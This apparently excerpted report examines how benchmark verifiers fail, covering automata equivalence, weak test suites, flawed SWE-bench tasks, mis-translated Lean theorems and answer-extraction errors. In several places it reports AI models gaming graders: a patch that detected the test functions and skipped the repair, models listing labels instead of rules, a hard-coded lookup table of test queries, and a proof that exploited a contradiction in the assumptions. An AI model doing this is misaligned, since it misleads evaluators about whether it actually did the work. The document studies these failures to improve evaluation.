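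Suppose the target language is all strings of a's and b's without 13 a's in a row, and a model submits a one-state machine that accepts everything. The target's minimal DFA has 14 states, of which 13 count the current run of a's from 0 to 12 and one is for strings that already contain 13 a's in a row. The shortest counterexample is a string of 13 a's, which is the maximum length of 14 + 1 − 2.

The random strings will probably miss the error. Only one string of length 13 contains 13 a's in a row, along with three strings of length 14 and eight of length 15. The program printed in the paper picks a length from 0 to 15, fills it with random letters, and repeats this until it has 2,000 different strings. That takes about 3,900 draws, because it keeps drawing the same short strings again. Each draw has a chance of

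(1/16) × (1/8,192 + 3/16,384 + 8/32,768) ≈ 1/29,000

of exposing the error, so the validator accepts the wrong machine with a probability of about 87%. The paper's text describes random lengths of 7 to 15 instead, and 2,000 draws of that kind give 88.5%.

A reviewer would notice a one-state answer at once. A more plausible mistake is to forbid 14 a's in a row instead of 13. Fewer strings expose that error, so the printed program would miss it about 91% of the time. A person reading a 15-state table could miss it too, but the pair search would find it at the fourteenth pair. The script also sets its random seed only once and draws new strings for each answer, so it could pass one model and fail another that submitted the same wrong machine.

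Shelat and colleagues acknowledge the gap by calling the automata that pass the validator only "likely correct". But they write that equivalence is "undecidable via finite testing alone", which is not true in their setting. It would be true if there were no known bound on the size of the submitted machine, but the model outputs a complete transition table and the benchmark has a reference table for every problem, so a program can decide equivalence by testing up to the limit, or much faster with the pair search.

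The gap probably changed few verdicts, because models' wrong answers tend to fail on short strings. For the problem about the fourth-to-last symbol, GPT-5.1 wrote a 33-state machine that rejects aaaa, even though that string meets both conditions. The counterexamples the team gave models as hints in its sample prompts have two to five symbols. Any wrong machines that passed both stages would have made the scores too high, so they can't explain the low results on unseen problems.

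### Complete suites with fewer strings

The pair search needs the answer's transition table. A grader that can only run the machine and check which strings it accepts has to use tests, but it doesn't need to test every string up to the limit. Tsun Chow's W-method, published in 1978, is a way to choose which strings to test.

For each state of the minimal reference DFA, the tester picks a string that leads to it, then adds every extension of these strings by one letter. The tester also needs a set W of endings such that, for any two states of the reference, some ending in W leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. The suite consists of each of these strings, extended or not, followed by each ending in W. It is complete for all answers that have no more states than the reference.

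In the even-number exercise, the empty string leads to "even" and a leads to "odd". Extending them by one letter gives a, b, aa and ab. W needs only the empty string, because one state accepts and the other rejects, so the suite is these four strings plus the empty string. To pass, an answer with at most two states must accept the empty string and reject a, so it has an accepting start state and a rejecting state that it enters on a. It must also accept b, so b leads from the start state back to itself. It must accept aa and reject ab, so from the rejecting state a leads back to the start state and b leads back to the rejecting state. Only the correct two-state machine meets all these conditions.

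For the language of strings without 13 a's in a row, the method uses 29 strings and 13 endings. Many of the combinations coincide, so the suite has 209 different strings. Testing every string up to the length limit for two 14-state machines would require 134,217,727 strings.

If the answer might have up to k more states than the reference, the tester has to insert every string of up to k letters between the chosen strings and the endings. With a two-letter alphabet and ten extra states, this can multiply the size of the suite by as much as 2,047. The tester also has to assume a maximum number of states, since they can't find out how many a machine has by running it. If the answer has more states than that maximum, the suite may not be complete.

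### Why programs have no such limit

A Python function written by a model has no known limit on its number of states, because it can use more memory as its input grows. Any finite test suite that leaves out a possible input will pass some wrong program, such as one that stores the expected outputs for the tested inputs and returns nonsense for everything else. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that a language model asked to write code that rewrites queries had produced a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

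No computer can calculate, from the length of a program, a limit on how far one has to test it, so there is no general formula like m + n − 2 for programs. Given any Turing machine M and an input for it, one can write a program that receives a number t, runs M on that input for t steps, and returns 1 if M has accepted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops. Suppose the reference always returns 0. If M never accepts, the two agree on every t. If M accepts after a trillion steps, the smallest counterexample is a trillion. If a computer could calculate a limit from the length of the program, it could test every t up to that limit and find out whether M ever accepts, which no program can do for every machine.

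Even with access to the source code, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes the same function as the reference. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide whether the function a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs compute the same function as the reference and others do not, so Rice's theorem applies.

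The proof again uses the acceptance problem. Given M and its input, one can write a program that first runs M on that input and then, if M accepts, behaves like the reference. This program is equivalent to the reference if M accepts, and otherwise never returns anything. An algorithm that could recognise every correct program could therefore determine whether M accepts.

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that can decide whether any given program is correct, but people can still prove that a particular program is correct. If a function has only a few thousand possible inputs, a test suite can contain all of them. But most coding benchmarks test only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and only measurement can show how often wrong programs pass.

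### What larger suites found

The EvalPlus project showed in 2023 that weak tests could change a benchmark score considerably. It enlarged the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, by a factor of 80. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the share of exercises that models solved within k attempts by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. They also cite the project's finding that 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong. The models of that time are long out of date.

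MBPP is another set of short Python exercises, each with about three tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared these tests with the enlarged suite from the EvalPlus project, which adds about 105 tests per exercise. Of a small model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the additional ones.

We can't conclude that 15.30% of the accepted programs were wrong, because the additional tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang also trained the model with the original tests as its reward and then examined all 2,821 programs that had earned the reward but failed the additional tests. Only 47.57% of these programs were wrong. In most of the other cases, the additional tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise did not allow, assumed an unstated convention or ran into a time or memory limit. For two other small models, the figures were 45.37% and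 62.78%.

Many of the 2,821 programs belong to the same few exercises, so the 95% interval for these shares is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. Zhang's first estimate was 68.84%, but it fell as the review found more defects in the additional tests.

The weak tests mainly distorted the training scores and had little effect on the models' ability. In training, models rewarded by the original tests scored 8.37 points higher than those rewarded by the additional tests. On new exercises graded by the additional tests, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower.

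### Wrong patches that pass on SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model an issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 Python projects on GitHub, along with the code as it stood before developers dealt with the issue. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass after the repair, and another checks that the patch has not broken anything else. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that if the first set passes, "this means the edit solves the issue".

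Rajan checked this by asking models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. The study covers 49 tasks from two of the 12 projects. It counts a task as vulnerable if it accepts a patch that behaves differently from the reference patch, the repair that the project's developers adopted, on at least one input. The first version of the study found 14 vulnerable tasks, which Gupta and Joshi cite as 28.5%. But on three of those tasks, the only "wrong" patches that passed were really the reference patch or trivial variants of it. The revised figure is therefore 11 of 49, or 22.4%, and Rajan added results for a stronger model:

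| Model that wrote the patches | Vulnerable tasks | Vulnerable on an input that the issue describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without part of the reference patch in its prompt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure of real errors, because two correct repairs can behave differently on inputs that the issue doesn't cover. But the vulnerability rate depends heavily on the model and the prompt as well as the tests. Some patches were plainly dishonest. One searched the call stack for two particular test functions and skipped the repair only when running inside them.

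These percentages show how often a wrong patch exists that can pass the tests, but models asked to solve the issue may rarely submit one. Rajan also examined 873 patches from a public training set that had passed their tests in ordinary use. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input that the issue described, but language models judged only 6.9% to be wrong in the main review. That figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how strictly one combines the main review with a second one, also done by language models.

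Estimates for another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, are much further apart. Rajan confirmed 12 errors among 1,344 passing patches, or 0.9%. An auditing system named TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on the same benchmark. The two audits looked at different models and attempts. Rajan also counted an error only if the patch behaved differently on a stated requirement and three model verdicts agreed that it was wrong. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound. Still, the estimates differ by a factor of nearly fifty, so the true error rate remains very uncertain.

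All these are shares of accepted answers that are wrong, which is not the same as the false acceptance rate α. In terms of α, the false rejection rate β and the model's true accuracy p, the share is

(1 − p)α / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

If a test suite accepts 5% of wrong answers (α) and rejects 10% of right ones (β), then 18% of the answers it accepts are wrong for a model that is right 20% of the time, and 1.4% for a model that is right 80% of the time. The same suite can therefore look poor when audited on a weak model's accepted answers and nearly perfect on a strong model's.

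### Correct patches that fail

The tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not have, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention.

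One task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, so that it takes type annotations into account. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests begin. In another task, the developers' original change fixed three separate bugs. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

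OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so the other 362 probably have fewer flaws. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, so flawed tests could account for much of the apparent room for improvement. The flawed tasks had passed a selection process in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to arrive at the 500.

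Models can still pass a test that demands an unstated detail if they remember the original repair from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. On such tasks, a higher score may reflect a better memory of the project's history. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, once judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

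OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers identified 249 broken tasks, and a review assisted by AI agents identified 200. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The benchmark's builders then spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or removing 480 tasks. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found that the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch.

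### Adding tests with language models

Benchmark builders can have language models write more tests, but they must check them. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches from the first version of the audit. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some had simple mistakes, such as importing from the wrong place, and at least one checked for the opposite of what the documentation says.

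Running each new test on the reference patch is an easy way to expose these defects. For 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data, Rajan used that check and newer models to obtain a test that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails. Such a test can still reject another correct patch.

Model-written tests can be wrong even when they run without trouble, because the model has to predict the correct output. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), two small models wrote tests for programming-contest problems. On inputs where three accepted programs all gave the same output, one model had predicted that output 27.79% of the time and the other 50.12%. Larger models may do much better.

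An alternative is to run a trusted program and use its output as the expected result, but this works only for inputs that the problem allows. Liang and colleagues found many generated inputs on which one accepted program gave an output but others failed or disagreed. Two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed a sample of 300 such inputs, and both judged about 94% invalid. A suite containing invalid inputs would reject correct programs whose output differs from the trusted program's, even though the problem defines no correct output for those inputs.

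### What tests can grade that automata cannot

Despite these errors, tests can grade things that an equivalence check can't. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django checked new usernames with a regular expression that accidentally allowed a line break at the end. The developers fixed this by replacing $, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, with \Z, which matches only at the end. Both expressions describe regular languages, so an equivalence checker could compare them and return the shortest counterexample, a single letter followed by a line break.

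However, the model has to submit a patch to Django, which is not a DFA. A correct patch could leave the expression alone and reject line breaks elsewhere in the code. A patch could also contain the right expression but never use it, or break another part of the framework. Tests run the actual software, with its libraries, and check what it does with a given username. They don't require a formal description of all of Django, and the model can solve the problem in any way that works.

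Working software can still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports on patches from SWE-bench Verified that passed the tests. It found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The patches came from 2024 and 2025 models, which could not revise their work after feedback, whereas human contributors normally can.

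FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, judges patches by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists criteria including correctness, the quality of the model's own tests, restraint in what the patch changes, style and adherence to the project's conventions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each patch using tests the model can't see and criteria written by the project's maintainers. A patch can therefore pass every test and still lose marks because it is badly written or changes too much.

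## Formal rules that do not match the question asked

The claim of mathematical certainty holds only if the verifier's rule matches the question, and a mismatch can take three forms. The rule can be too weak and accept wrong answers, or it can be too strict, or even impossible to satisfy, and reject correct ones. It can also test a substitute property, one that correct answers usually have but that a model can produce without solving the task.

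*Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating verifiers, describes a task on which two verifiers err in opposite directions. The task is to find certain positions in protein sequences. In the training examples, these positions all hold the amino acid cysteine. The Veritas verifier checks only the format of the answer and whether every listed position holds a cysteine, so it would accept an arbitrary choice of cysteines. The verifier from Qwen Code, a coding agent, predicts the positions with a rule fitted to the training examples and requires an exact match. Its prediction is wrong, so it rejects the only correct answer. One agent had planned to "solve the problem myself first" and use the result as the ground truth, although the instructions warned against this.

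### A palindrome machine that cannot accept abba

Dong and colleagues illustrate ChomskyBench with a palindrome task that has a related fault. The prompt lists 16 transitions for a machine that is supposed to recognise even-length palindromes over a and b, and the model must report four values from the machine's run on abba.

The machine marks the first letter, moves to the other end, marks a matching letter there, returns, and repeats this with the letters further in. State q1 searches for a matching a, q2 searches for a matching b, and q3 moves back. The tape has a $ at each end.

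| State | On a | On b | On $ | On X or Y | On Z or W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q0 | write X, go right in q1 | write Y, go right in q2 | accept | no entry | no entry |
| q1 | go right, **or** write Z and go left in q3 | go right | go left | no entry | no entry |
| q2 | go right | go right, **or** write W and go left in q3 | go left | no entry | no entry |
| q3 | go left | go left | go right in q0 | go right in q0 | no entry |

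Suppose the machine starts in q0 on the first letter of abba. It writes X and moves right in q1, past both b's, to the last a, where the table has two entries. The first moves the machine to the end marker, from which it returns to the same a and the same two entries. With the second, the machine writes Z, moves left to X, steps right in q0, and writes Y over the first b.

Now it reads the second b in q2, where the table again has two entries. If it moves right, it reaches Z, and q2 has no entry for Z. If it writes W and turns left, it reaches Y, steps right in q0 and reads W, and q0 has no entry for W. So every run either gets stuck or moves back and forth between the last a and the end marker forever, and none reaches the accepting state. The same thing happens with every other palindrome except the empty string, because the machine can never get back to an end marker in q0.

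A linear-bounded automaton may be nondeterministic, so two entries for one situation are not an error in themselves. Such a machine accepts a string if at least one run accepts, but no run accepts abba. A nondeterministic machine also has no single number of steps to report. The shortest runs here get stuck after 9 or 10 steps, and each detour to the end marker adds two.

The verifier evidently uses more information than the prompt contains. A comment in its code reads "context will determine which applies", and the function that selects a transition takes the head position, the tape and the history of directions as inputs, as well as the state and symbol. The printed example omits the body of that function and of the simulation loop, so it doesn't show which answer the verifier counts as correct.

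A model could guess that the designers meant the machine to turn around when it reads a Z or W, and to mark a letter only after turning. The machine would then accept abba with two marks of each kind. This takes 15 steps if q0 accepts as soon as it reads W, or 17 if q0 continues to the end marker, where the printed table does specify acceptance. Both repairs are sensible, but ChomskyBench's accuracy score requires every value to be right, so at most one can pass.

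The result also depends on where the simulation starts. The verifier passes the string to the simulator with its end markers, as $abba$. If the simulation started on the left marker, then under the printed table the machine would accept every input in one step.

This is one item out of 115, so it doesn't show how many others have gaps. But the team chose to print it, and it passed the cross-check between the team's two groups. That check can't detect this kind of fault, because two programmers who both know how a palindrome machine should behave may fill the gaps in the table in the same way. Their programs would then agree, even though the model has to work without the missing rules. A better test would run the transition table exactly as it appears in the prompt and report every missing or duplicate entry it reaches.

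### An odd pattern in the scores

Another ChomskyBench result gives a reason to look at more items. Dong and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3.1 32 times on every task and counted a task as solved if any attempt was correct.

| Level | Solved in one attempt, on average | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| Deterministic context-free | 18.3% | 46.2% |
| Nondeterministic context-free | 21.9% | 64.7% |
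| Context-sensitive | 9.1% | 44.4% |
| Recursively enumerable | 9.5% | 30.4% |

The model did worst on the regular tasks, which should be the easiest. The percentages in the last column match 3 of 22, 12 of 26, 11 of 17, 12 of 27 and 7 of 23 tasks, which add up to 45 of 115. So the model failed all 32 attempts on 19 of the 22 regular tasks.

Faulty items would produce this pattern, since repeated attempts rarely help when the expected answer is wrong. But so would a model that makes the same mistake every time, or regular tasks with unusually long inputs. Qwen3-235B solved 41.7% of the regular tasks in a single attempt, so the verifier accepts answers to many of them. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 20.8% in one attempt with its reasoning mode on, more than it solved in 32 attempts with it off.

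The pattern is therefore a reason to audit the regular tasks, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong with them. The audit would best start with tasks that no model has solved, especially those where several models agree on an answer that the verifier rejects.

### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers apply the strictest rules of any grader. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel works properly, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement. But most benchmark problems are first written in English, and the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the English one.

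*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five benchmarks that ask models to prove theorems in Lean, ranging in size from CombiBench, with 100 problems, to FormalMath, with 5,560. Many of the faults it looks for come from a convention in Lean and its mathematics library that every operation returns a value for every input. Dividing by zero gives zero, for example, as does taking the square root of a negative number. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also zero. These conventions are convenient for experts, but they can change the meaning of a carelessly translated problem.

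The audit program searches each statement for such operations. When it finds a division, it tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that the divisor can't be zero, and it reports the division only if the proof attempt fails. Other checks look for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, or try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions.

The program produced 4,833 findings, most of which are only warnings, since the program can overlook an assumption that makes the operation safe. For 398 of the findings, it also produced a certificate that a machine can check. The audit counts findings separately for each of 13 versions of the five benchmarks, so neither figure is the number of faulty problems. For example, two versions of miniF2F contain the same statements, and each contributes 74 findings. Of the certified findings, 208 are in ProverBench and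 141 are in FormalMath. In ProverBench, 199 of the 208 are facts that its files declare as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so a model could simply cite them.

One FormalMath problem shows what truncated subtraction can do. It concerns two sets of numbers:

M = {a² + 1} and N = {b² − 4b + 5}, where a and b are positive integers.

M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, while N contains the same numbers and also 1. The theorem is that M is a proper subset of N, which is true. But in the Lean version b is a natural number, so b² − 4b comes out as zero for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4. N then starts at 5 and no longer contains 2, so the formal theorem is false, and even a model that understands the problem perfectly will fail it.

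One CombiBench problem is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version was false because it did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point. The version also treated each point as the midpoint of itself and itself, so the 997 points themselves counted as red. Correcting only the first mistake would have made the theorem true but weaker than the original problem. The current version corrects both.

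A different mistake in CombiBench made a hard problem trivial. The problem concerns an infinite word of a's and b's that repeats with minimal period N. In the Lean version, "minimal" was written as the assumption that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period and the assumptions contradict each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and a model used this one to prove the theorem in a few lines without doing any of the combinatorics. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous because no case meets its assumptions. The benchmark's builders have since corrected the statement.

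Sometimes the English problem is itself wrong, and a faithful translation would carry the error into Lean. A ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, the left side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct left side is u + x√3, which for this solution equals 1, the zeroth power.

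The mismatch can also arise separately for each answer if the grader translates the model's answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Gupta and Joshi cite one such system, in which 84.5% of accepted answers were correct.

### Why defects both raise and lower scores

A translator who adds an assumption or drops part of the conclusion makes a theorem easier to prove, while one who drops an assumption or strengthens the conclusion makes it harder to prove, or false. One International Mathematical Olympiad problem from 1983 requires a proof of an inequality and of when equality holds, but some versions of miniF2F require only the inequality. Another miniF2F problem defines an operation by a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and requires a proof that 2 ∗ 6 is 100, but one version requires only a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, which is plain arithmetic.

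A formal statement can be weaker than the intended problem without anyone noticing until a model solves it. Problem 124 from a well-known collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős is an example. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the AI system Aristotle solved a formal version that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

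To measure the opposite effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets and corrected them by hand. The original versions were unprovable, and neither of the two models tested had solved any of them. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The experiment is small and the models are weak by current standards, so the exact counts matter less than the fact that the original problems were scored as failures however capable the model was. The corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook exercises, instead strengthens many statements that had been too weak, and the models' pass rates fell.

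The two effects can partly cancel, which makes them hard to notice in an average. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's statements are impossible to prove and another 5% are trivial. A model that can prove 60% of the sound statements scores 59%, which is close to its true rate. But a model that can prove 10% of them scores 14%, and one that can prove 90% scores 86%, so the real gap of 80 points between these two models shrinks to 72. A perfect model would score 95%, and its developers might spend a long time looking for a nonexistent weakness.

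### A trivial step in a proof is harmless

Vacuity is a problem in a theorem's statement, not in the steps of its proof. A dispute over the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows why the distinction matters. L. Alpöge released the proof in November 2026 as an archive of 175,187 files. A critic, Nielsen, pointed out that one geometric condition in the argument is "True", so everything satisfies it, and concluded that the archive did not contain a proof.

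Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the archive, which took 52 hours, and traced everything the theorem depends on. The archive does contain the trivial condition, but the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Lean's main mathematics library defines it, and the proof relies only on that library's three standard axioms. A pointless step, such as a proof that 2 = 2, does not make a valid proof invalid. In the CombiBench problem about periods, the contradiction was among the assumptions of the theorem itself, whereas the theorem in the archive has no assumptions.

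To check that this theorem matches the question, a mathematician has to read one short statement, that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. Schiller also wrote the statement out in full as a new theorem, and Lean accepted the archive's proof of it. A benchmark with thousands of newly translated problems needs this kind of check for each problem, and few of those problems use definitions that so many people have already examined.

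### Substitute properties

Benchmark builders sometimes check an easier property when the one that matters is difficult to check. In ChomskyBench, for example, Dong and colleagues write that their tasks require a verifiable trace of the machine's execution, but the palindrome task requires only four values. A model could work out the number of steps from the length of the string without following the run. A verifier could check the whole run line by line almost as easily.

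*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al., 2026) describes a case in which models learned to exploit a formal check that stood in for the question asked. Each task gives labeled examples and asks the model for a logical rule that explains the labels. The verifier checks whether the model's rule predicts each example's label. Suppose there are six objects, and the first, fourth and fifth are labeled "yes" because they are red and round. The intended answer is "red and round", but the verifier also accepts "the first, the fourth or the fifth object" because that rule predicts all six labels too.

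Some models systematically listed labels instead of finding a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Helff and colleagues found this shortcut in models such as GPT-5 and Olmo3, whose training had rewarded them for passing automatic checks, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which had not had such training.

They detected the shortcut with a stricter verifier that also tests the answer on a task with the same logical structure. In the six-object example, one could give the objects new names in a different order. "Red and round" would still predict every label, but the list of names would not. Models rewarded using the label-only verifier learned the shortcut, which disappeared when they used the stricter verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reward and the models' real performance began to diverge after about 250 training steps with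 the label-only verifier.

Renaming the objects doesn't expose a rule that picks them out by an accidental feature instead of by name. If the fourth object happens to be the only one with three corners, a rule can refer to "the one with three corners" and still work after any change of names. *INDUCTION* (2026) tests for this by applying the rules to new examples. In its tasks, a model must write a single logical formula that defines a concept in several small artificial worlds, and a program checks the formula exactly. Among the formulas that passed, short ones close to the reference worked much better in new worlds than long ones. Proof that a formula fits the given worlds can therefore be weak evidence that the model found the concept.

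Scripts that grade AI agents have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading tool-using models whose exploit rates ranged from zero to 22.3%.

### Ways to check a specification

For regular languages, it is easy to check whether a reference matches the question. Two people independently write a DFA from the English sentence, and a program compares the two machines. If one person forgot that zero is an even number, the program will return the empty string as an input on which the machines disagree, and the two can settle which is right by rereading the question. This check fails only if both people make the same mistake, or if both read an ambiguous sentence one way and the model reads it the other way.

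Lean statements need other methods, because no program can decide in general whether two mathematical statements are equivalent. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) combined several methods while translating a large reference work on mathematical functions into Lean.

Their vacuity check takes a finished proof, replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, and runs the proof again. If the proof still goes through, it never used the conclusion, probably because it derived a contradiction from the assumptions. This check found an error that every model judge in the study had missed, in a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integral with positive real and imaginary parts. The source orders these zeros by distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed a list of all of them in which the real part always increases. No such list exists, because there are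 zeros arbitrarily close to the real axis and, by symmetry, to the imaginary axis, so no zero has the smallest real part and can come first.

The vacuity check needs a proof, which a new benchmark may not have, and it detects a contradiction only if the proof uses it. A simpler version tests whether a standard one-line proof is enough, but this often raises false alarms because some good theorems are easy to prove.

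Counterexample search detects false statements. Mei and Douglas evaluate both sides of a formula numerically at sample points in its domain. In one dataset, this check flagged 41 statements previously labeled "correct", and expert review found a real defect in every one. One of them claimed, for a whole class of functions, that a certain error is at most a constant times a power of |z|. For the function eᶻ and one choice of the power, the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for every constant C when z is nonzero and close enough to zero. The model judges had correctly rated the Lean translation as faithful, but the English statement it translated was false.

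However, this method can't detect a statement that is too weak. If a translator drops half of the conclusion or restricts the theorem to a smaller domain, the weaker statement is still true at every point the program tests. The search can also miss a false statement that fails only at isolated points, and it can't be used for many definitions, limits and infinite sums.

Finding a missing part requires comparing the formal statement with the original English. In back-translation, one language model translates the Lean statement into English without access to the original or any comments in the code, so it can't use them to fill in what the statement ought to say. A second model then compares the translation with the original, but it can miss differences. It failed to detect that the Fresnel statement ordered the zeros by the wrong quantity.

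Mei and Douglas accept a statement only if none of their checks flags it. The table compares this method with a single verdict from GPT-5.5 on three sets of statements that people had labelled correct or incorrect. The first set comes from their own project, the second is ProofNet, and the third, Beyond Compilation, contains graduate-level problems.

| Statements | Method | Incorrect statements accepted | Correct statements flagged |
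| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own project | all checks | 1.7% | 45.1% |
| Own project | GPT-5.5 alone | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| ProofNet | all checks | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 alone | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Beyond Compilation | all checks | 2.8% | 38.4% |
| Beyond Compilation | GPT-5.5 alone | 9.4% | 11.4% |

The combined method misses far fewer errors but flags many more sound statements. This is usually preferable for a benchmark, because a person has to review each flagged statement only once, while an undetected error affects every model tested. The labels are not fully reliable either, as expert review found defects in 61 statements from Beyond Compilation that had been labeled "correct".

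Ammanamanchi and colleagues got similar results when they asked language models to look for translation errors in 92 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its objections were justified. The problems came from collections of known errors, so a smaller share of the objections would be justified on a cleaner benchmark. Newer models may do better.

Another approach is to plant errors. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) covers ladder diagrams, a graphical language for programming industrial machinery. For some of its programs, the builders know the right verdict because they inserted the fault. Other verdicts rest on expert reading, or on agreement between verification tools followed by a manual audit. The audit caught a plausible but wrong property that would have mislabeled a program with an endless loop.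 Planted faults are a good test of whether a specification is strict enough, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

People ultimately have to decide what the question means, and they rarely check every item. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* that Lean compiled all 76 of their tasks, but that they compared only selected statements with the mathematical source, mainly those they considered risky.

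Experts who audit formal statements also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a ProofNet linear algebra exercise as an example of a missing assumption. The textbook considers a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V and asks for a subspace that meets the map's null space only in zero and has the same image under the map as V. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call necessary for the theorem. But the null space has a complement in any vector space, and that complement is the required subspace. The proof for infinite dimensions uses the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the textbook's.

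## Faults in answer extraction and in the verifier's code

A verifier that is meant to apply the right rule can still return a wrong verdict if it receives something other than the model's answer or if its code has a bug. Both faults are easier to measure than a mismatched specification, because once people agree on the rule, they can usually tell whether an answer satisfies it. Most measurements come from mathematics benchmarks, where the answer is short and the grader compares it with a reference.

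### One answer in four steps

Suppose a question asks what share of all ten-letter strings of a's and b's contain an even number of a's. The reference answer is \frac{1}{2}, written in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. A model reasons for a page and ends its reply with \boxed{0.5}, the LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer. The grader then goes through four steps:

| Step | What it does here | A possible fault |
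| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | finds 0.5 in the box | it looks for the words "Final answer" and finds nothing |
| Normalisation | removes spaces, dollar signs and other decoration | it leaves a full stop attached to the answer |
| Parsing | turns the characters into a number | it can't read an interval or a matrix |
| Comparison | establishes that 0.5 equals 1/2 | it compares characters, which differ |

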